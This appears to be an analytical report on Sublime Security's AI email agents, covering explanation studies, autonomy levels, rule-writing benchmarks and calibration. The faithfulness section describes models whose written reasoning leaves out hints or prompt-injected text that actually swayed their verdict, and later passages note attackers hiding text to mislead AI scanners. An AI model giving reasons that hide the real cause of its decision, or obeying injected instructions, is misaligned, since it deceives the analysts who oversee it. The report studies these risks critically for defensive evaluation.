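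The two statements cannot both be true if "exactly why" refers to what caused the verdict. A customer can see the evidence that ASA collected and the argument it wrote, but not how much each piece of evidence affected the verdict. The admission is also hard to reconcile with Sublime Security's *Attack Score* documentation, which still offers the two to five signals that contribute most to a verdict. Filar and Luthra may have meant only ASA or the detection rules, though they did not say so. In that case, Sublime can explain its simpler model more precisely than the agent that handles the harder messages. The company was still planning a full record of the model, instructions and tools behind each verdict, which only its own staff would see at first.

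### Persuasive explanations and checkable ones

Newer studies suggest that the form of an explanation affects whether analysts use it well. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) tested four forms on 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Each person judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each form.

| Form of explanation | Correct decisions | Average time |
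|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 seconds |
| Written reason of two or three sentences | 71% | 16.7 seconds |
| What would have changed the verdict | 78% | 21.2 seconds |
| Confidence display with an optional written reason | 82% | 19.1 seconds |

People read the written reasons fastest, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. The difference between the two most accurate forms was not statistically significant. Rajhans, who works for the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, did not include alerts without explanations, so the study cannot show how much explanations helped overall.

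A field study, *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), offers better evidence about real work. The researchers spent 14 months in a university's security team, where two of them worked as analysts. They built an AI agent that gathered evidence about an alert and drafted a report, and experienced analysts could choose to use it during the last four months. The analysts reused its output in more than 90% of cases. The researchers concluded that accuracy was not enough and that ease of checking seemed to matter most. The agent laid out evidence as an analyst would and, after feedback, added screenshots of the pages it had looked up.

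Banstola and colleagues estimated a time saving of 30–50% for the heaviest users, but their baseline was analysts' own estimates of how long manual work took. Reusing a report also does not prove that it was right. Still, the study supports the part of ASA's design that links each finding to a tool's output. An analyst can open the link or check the sender's history without trusting the agent's account of its own reasoning.

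### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

The reasons a language model writes may not match what produced the verdict. SHAP values don't have this problem because software calculates them from the model's scores. They describe the model's behaviour even when they are hard to read.

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Researchers call it faithful if it reflects how the model reached the answer. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), reasoning is faithful if the prompt affects the answer only through the chain of thought, and unfaithful if the prompt can also affect the answer directly, in a way that does not appear in the text.

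Researchers test for shortcuts by adding a misleading hint to a question. If the model changes its answer to match the hint but never mentions the hint, its written reasoning has left out a cause of that answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments by Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) in which models often did this. It also cites Boppana and colleagues (2026), who found that a model may keep writing its reasoning long after it has settled on an answer.

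These experiments did not test ASA, but an attacker's email can contain the same kind of hint. In prompt injection, an attacker places text in a model's input to make the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. If such text changed ASA's verdict, the report might cite a clean attachment and a familiar sender without mentioning the text. Filar had named injection as one of the faults that an explanation would make visible, but the hint experiments suggest that it may be among the faults least likely to appear in an explanation.

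*Legibility is Not Interpretability* also reports contrary evidence from Emmons and colleagues (2025), who found that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task. Some of ASA's work fits that description, since it cannot determine where a link leads without following it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds an objection from Zaman and Srivastava (2026) that when a model omits an influential cue, its account may be incomplete because of limited computation rather than unfaithful. That distinction matters to researchers, but either kind of account is a problem for an analyst if it leaves out the decisive cue.

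Filar's posts suggest he would reply that customers need not rely on the written reasoning alone. Filar and Luthra say that people can audit it, and that Sublime separately measures how often verdicts are right, how well the agent's stated confidence matches those results, and how far off its wrong verdicts are. In *Trust, Then Autonomy*, Filar (2026) tells buyers to ask for the catch rate and false positive rate as well as the reasons a system works. These measurements are a good answer to the worry about wrong verdicts, because an error rate measured against reliable labels would be informative even if every explanation were false. But they do not show that a customer can see why ASA reached a particular verdict. Filar also holds that a black box cannot earn full autonomy however good its numbers are, and by that standard an agent whose written reasons may not be its real ones is still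 partly a black box.

Sublime changes parts of an email to see which changes alter ASA's verdict. Filar and Luthra describe using this test to find weaknesses before attackers do. They don't describe using it to check whether ASA's explanations are true, but it could help with that too. If ASA calls an email malicious because of a link, removing the link should make the email look less malicious. The test would need to track confidence as well as the verdict, because an email with several bad signs might still be judged malicious without any one of them. *Position* (2026) describes a similar check, in which researchers change the factors that a model cited as decisive and see whether its behaviour changes as its reasoning implies.

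## Deciding how far to trust AI agents, 2025–2026

Explanations and error rates matter most when software acts on its own verdicts. In 2026 Filar discussed with podcast host Patrick Gray when a customer should allow that. Their conversation appeared in *Risky Business #837*, an episode by Wilson, Boileau and Gray released on 13 May. Sublime sponsored the episode, and the programme notes describe a market with "AI fatigue".

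Filar recalled that around 2016, people at security conferences scoffed when he said he used maths to catch malware. Now he meets less resistance. A buyer's superiors will often fund a project but want the latest technology, which is AI, in return. Buyers also use chatbots every day, and Filar wondered whether this familiarity makes them ask fewer hard questions than they should. These are one vendor's impressions from its own sales meetings, but they describe a different problem from the one he faced at Endgame, where he had to persuade sceptics.

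Gray said nobody expected the older machine learning products to be perfect, but people treat one mistake by a newer AI product as proof that the technology is rubbish. Filar blamed the marketing and the way a chatbot agrees when corrected, which leads people to think it has learned and will not repeat the mistake. Security vendors mostly use other companies' models and do not retrain them after each correction.

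According to Filar, customers ask before a trial whether anyone has red-teamed an AI agent and where their data goes. Once the agent is running in their environment, they ask whether its training data resembles their own email and at what point they should let it act alone.

### Trust, Then Autonomy

Filar presented "Trust, Then Autonomy", a framework for deciding how far to trust AI agents, at the AKJ AI Security Summit on 7 May 2026 and published it on Sublime's blog six days later. He argues that autonomy is something the customer grants "on the basis of evidence, over time", and that a vendor cannot sell it as a feature.

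The framework has five autonomy levels, which Filar compared on the podcast to the levels for self-driving cars. The table applies them to an invented agent that can quarantine an email, which removes it from the inbox but lets an administrator restore it. The last column comes from Sublime Security's full guide.

| Level | What the quarantine agent does | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assisted | Lists suspicious links and the sender's history. An analyst decides and acts. | Benchmark results |
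| 2. Guided | Recommends quarantine and gives reasons. Nothing moves until an analyst approves. | A repeatable set of tests |
| 3. Supervised | Quarantines within set limits, such as only emails that employees have reported. An analyst reviews its decisions later. | Red-team results |
| 4. Conditional | Quarantines well-tested kinds of phishing alone and passes anything else to an analyst. | Continuous monitoring |
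| 5. Full autonomy | Quarantines every well-understood kind of attack alone. | Its record at Level 4 |

Filar does not think everyone should aim for Level 5. He writes that a well-designed Level 2 system is better than a poorly designed Level 4 one, and that some organisations will never want full autonomy.

A buyer should judge the vendor before testing a product. Filar sorts vendors into three stages. A vendor at the "crawl" stage relies on demonstrations and cannot compare one version of its product with the next. A vendor at the "walk" stage has defined benchmarks and a method others could repeat. A vendor at the "run" stage can show how its product's performance has changed over many months and how it compares with that of human analysts.

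The customer then extends autonomy in three steps:

1. Test the agent in the customer's own environment, starting at Level 2 and going no higher than Level 3.
2. Once it is live, ask for its catch rate and false positive rate, and for the reasons it works.
3. Loosen control gradually, from approving every action, to reviewing actions afterwards, to letting the agent act alone.

Filar also gives buyers six questions for vendors:

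- Where is the product on the scale, and what happens when it reaches its limits?
- What does it get wrong, and how will the customer find out?
- Have both the vendor's staff and outsiders red-teamed it?
- Can the customer see the method of evaluation as well as the results?
- If it makes a bad decision at 3 a.m., how far does the damage spread, and how does the customer undo it?
- What could the customer show a regulator who asked about a particular decision?

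His 2018 advice to buyers concentrated on training data, but this list also covers the product's mistakes and how the vendor measures its results.

Filar also claims that most products sold as "autonomous" still need a human and belong at Level 1 or 2. He gives no count of products, and Sublime's guide doesn't include one either. The university security team described earlier fits the claim, because its analysts chose when to use their agent and checked its reports. But this is only one team, and it built its own agent, so the example is weak evidence about what vendors sell.

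### Testing an agent that writes detection rules

Sublime has published more evidence for its Autonomous Detection Engineer (ADÉ) than for most of its AI. ADÉ is an agent that examines a malicious email and writes a rule in Sublime's Message Query Language (MQL) to catch similar ones. In *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity*, Bertiger, Filar and colleagues (2025) compared ADÉ's rules with those of Sublime's human experts. They presented the paper at CAMLIS that October.

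The researchers removed one human rule at a time from the material ADÉ could consult. They gave ADÉ a single email that the missing rule would have caught and asked it to write a replacement. Then they ran the original rule and the replacement on about 45,000 emails that people had submitted to Sublime over 14 days and that human experts had labeled.

The detection score averages the share of a rule's alerts that are real attacks and the share that are real attacks no other rule catches.

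Score = ½ × (true positives / alerts + unique true positives / alerts)

**Cost** is the price of each attempt multiplied by the number of attempts ADÉ needs to produce a rule that the software accepts as valid MQL.

A program scores the rule's robustness by inspecting its text. The score rises if the rule looks for signs of behaviour, such as an unusual sender, and falls if it relies on exact matches for things an attacker can easily change, such as a web address.

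The paper lists 18 rules and reports results for 11. The following totals add up the results for those 11, so an email that two rules caught counts twice.

| | Human rules | ADÉ's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious emails caught | 3,345 | 740 |
| False positives | 66 | 16 |
| Share of alerts that were real | 98.1% | 97.9% |

ADÉ's rules caught less than a quarter as many attacks as the human versions, and their alerts were about as reliable overall. In *More than plausible nonsense*, a post on Sublime's blog, Filar and Bertiger (2025) wrote that ADÉ often reached "near-perfect precision". That is true of ten of the 11 rules, which raised no false alerts. The other rule, for emails impersonating the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, raised all 16 false alerts. It was also the only one to catch more attacks than the human version, 116 against 33.

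The detection score obscures differences in how many malicious emails the rules catch, because it divides by each rule's own alerts. For fake voicemail notifications, the human-written rule caught 304 malicious emails with 40 false positives and scored 0.83, while ADÉ's rule caught six with no false positives and scored 0.92. By this measure, ADÉ beat the humans on five rules, lost on five and tied on one, which makes the results look much closer than they were.

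Bertiger and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was "somewhat apples to oranges", since ADÉ saw one email while the human rule writers drew on a large collection. Sublime also uses these rules to send emails for further checks, so a narrow rule can still fill a gap. The results support using ADÉ to respond quickly to a missed attack, but not to replace the people who write broad rules.

The other two measures are weaker. ADÉ needed one to three attempts per rule, at a cost of $1.51 to $5.13, but these figures only cover producing valid syntax, which doesn't make a rule correct. In *MQL Benchmark*, Filar and Sharath later tested how well language models turn plain-English descriptions into MQL, using 4,326 examples. The best model wrote valid code 92% of the time, but only 63% of its answers were both valid and close enough in meaning for another AI model to accept. Nearly a third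 of its valid rules therefore failed that check. The tested models lacked ADÉ's tools for trying a rule on past email and revising it, so ADÉ may do better.

ADÉ's rules scored between 66 and 72 on robustness, and the human rules between 60 and 73. The paper labels these numbers "brittleness", so a high score would be bad. In their post, however, Filar and Bertiger describe a score above 68 as the sign of a durable rule. The two sets of rules scored about the same, but a reader cannot tell whether those scores are good or poor. The researchers did not try to evade the rules and left that for future work, although Filar has recommended since 2018 that people attack their own models.

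*CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026), by Microsoft researchers, is a broader test of the same job. It gave AI agents published reports about attacks and logs from re-enactments on Linux machines and Microsoft's cloud. They had to find the right data, test queries and write a detection rule. The rule's quality counted for 65% of the score and the steps towards it for 35%. The best of 16 model configurations, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.637 out of 1, including 0.372 of the 0.65 available for the rule itself (57%). Stronger models have come out since the March paper, so these scores probably understate what agents can do now. At the time, they were a good reason to have a person review each rule, as Sublime does by default.

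### Calibration and the Brier score

An agent at Level 4 has to recognise which emails to hand to a person. That depends on its calibration, or how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated agent is 97% confident in each of 1,000 verdicts, about 970 should be correct.

In their June 2026 post, Filar and Luthra describe a hypothetical agent whose high-confidence "malicious" verdicts are right 97% of the time one month but 91% after a change of model. If a customer let this agent quarantine email, the number of harmless messages in every 1,000 quarantined would rise from 30 to 90, with no drop in the agent's confidence to warn the customer.

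Sublime also uses the Brier score, which is the mean of (p − y)². Here p is the confidence as a fraction, and y is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. A perfect score is 0. A confident mistake costs far more than a hesitant one: being wrong at 97% adds 0.94 to the total, and being wrong at 60% adds 0.36. For 1,000 verdicts at 97% confidence, the scores are:

- 970 right: (970 × 0.03² + 30 × 0.97²) / 1,000 ≈ 0.029
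- 910 right: (910 × 0.03² + 90 × 0.97²) / 1,000 ≈ 0.086

The Brier score combines accuracy and calibration, so it needs a calibration curve beside it. If the developers fixed the second agent's overconfidence by making it report 91%, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its score would improve only from 0.086 to 0.082 because it would still be wrong 90 times in 1,000. Calibrated confidence helps a customer decide what to automate, but it does not make the agent better at spotting phishing.

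### What Sublime does and what it plans

Filar and Luthra write that Sublime also keeps a set of test emails that the model never sees. If an agent's confidence falls below a threshold, it returns "unknown" and an analyst takes over. The post separates existing practice from plans in most places:

| Area | In place | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Tests of each change against injection attempts from real emails | A public classification of these attacks |
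| Calibration | Internal measurements | A published schedule for calibration reports |
| Autonomy | Passive and active modes for ASA; analyst review of ADÉ's rules by default | Separate draft, evaluation and production stages for ADÉ's rules |
| Red-teaming | Internal tests and outside penetration tests | An AI agent that writes malicious emails to fool ASA |

Filar and Luthra write that a fall like the one from 97% to 91% "blocks release", but they also list a commitment to block such releases among their plans, so it is hard to tell whether they already do this.

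The post contains no calibration curve, Brier score, error rate or red-team result, although Filar and Luthra write that a vendor who cannot show how confidence relates to correctness has not measured whether its system is safe to automate. Sublime may have good numbers, but a customer who reads the post learns only which numbers to request.

That standard comes from Filar and Luthra's checklist of six controls for AI that reads attackers' material. They write that vendors without proof of these controls are "running a demo". Three should exist before an agent handles real attacks: a collection of prompt injections for testing, a record of each decision, and an internal red team. A calibration report and a policy on autonomy levels become more important as the agent gains power. The sixth is a circuit breaker, which stops the agent when its behaviour crosses a set limit.

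Sublime did not fully meet the checklist in June because it was still planning a circuit breaker, although customers could already set both agents to full autonomy. The "unknown" verdict provides some of the same protection for single emails, but it would not stop an agent that had begun misjudging many emails with high confidence. This gap is public only because Filar and Luthra disclosed it, which few marketing posts would do.

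The June checklist is also stricter than the guide from the month before, which doesn't list red-team results as evidence until Level 3. The checklist's order makes more sense, because an agent at Level 2 already reads emails from attackers, and its advice can mislead the analyst who approves its actions.

Filar wrote in April that Sublime's platform checks permissions outside the model, so even a manipulated agent cannot exceed them. According to the June post, however, the company has not fully specified which tool calls each agent may make.

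### Objections to earned autonomy

Filar's employer, Sublime Security, sells agents that customers can grade on his scale. The guide ends by applying the framework to two of them, ASA and ADÉ. It states that both can move from guided to fully autonomous, but gives no results to show which level is justified for either. The properties the framework requires, such as cited evidence and audit trails, are also ones that Sublime advertises. Sublime's marketing does not always follow the framework. On a page headed with the framework's name, the company promotes "autonomous protection by default, with control on demand". The slogan may refer to its ordinary email filtering, since Sublime's *Autonomous Security Analyst* page describes ASA as inactive until a customer turns it on.

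Filar's best defence is his first step, in which customers test the agent on their own email and so need not rely on Sublime's figures. But the framework sets no error rate or amount of testing for each level, so a customer could follow it and still promote an agent too early. Suppose analysts check 300 quarantined emails and find no mistakes. An agent with a true error rate of 1% would pass that test about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. At 1,000 quarantines a day, it would wrongly quarantine about ten messages daily.

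*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, presents a rival scale that relies less on the vendor and the customer. It defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. A very capable agent can have little autonomy if its developer makes it ask before every action.

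Filar rejects the idea that vendors build autonomy in, but his view and the essay's are more compatible than that suggests, because the customer chooses which of the developer's modes to switch on. In practice, they disagree about who should check the agent. The essay proposes that an outside body test each agent and certify the highest level at which it may operate, and that developers renew the certificate if they change the model or its tools. Filar asks for outside red-teaming but leaves the final judgement to the customer, who may lack the time or skill to make it.

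The essay also warns that people who approve an agent's actions may start clicking "yes" without paying attention. This is a serious problem for Filar's scale because approvals at Level 2 supply much of the evidence for moving to Level 3, so an agent could earn a good record from analysts who had stopped checking it. A customer could guard against this by having a second analyst judge a sample of emails without seeing the agent's verdict.

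A single level for a whole product can also be too coarse. A mistaken warning banner on an email does little harm, and an administrator can restore a quarantined message but not a permanently deleted one. A company might reasonably let one agent add banners on its own, review its quarantines afterwards and approve every deletion. The May guide's question about where "your product" sits on the scale invites a single answer, but in June Filar and Luthra moved towards separate levels when they wrote that an agent earns its level "per agent, per action".

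Filar sensibly limits "full autonomy" (Level 5) to well-understood scenarios, but the agent itself decides whether a new email belongs to one. If an attacker makes a new kind of fraud look like a routine invoice, the agent may confidently judge it harmless and have no reason to ask for help. The guide lists audit trails at this level but no human control, whereas the Knight Institute's scale keeps an emergency off-switch even at its highest level.

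Attackers also make an agent's past results a poor guide to its future ones. They can study what it misses, and some already hide text in emails to mislead AI scanners. An agent's record at Level 4 covers only earlier attacks, and promoting it to Level 5 gives attackers more reason to look for new ones. Filar writes that attackers adapt to each customer's environment and that trust requires "rigorous, ongoing evaluation". On the podcast he added that whether a mistake reduces trust depends on how quickly the vendor fixes it and how well the vendor explains what happened. His framework describes in detail how an agent moves up the levels but has no rule for when a customer should move it back down.
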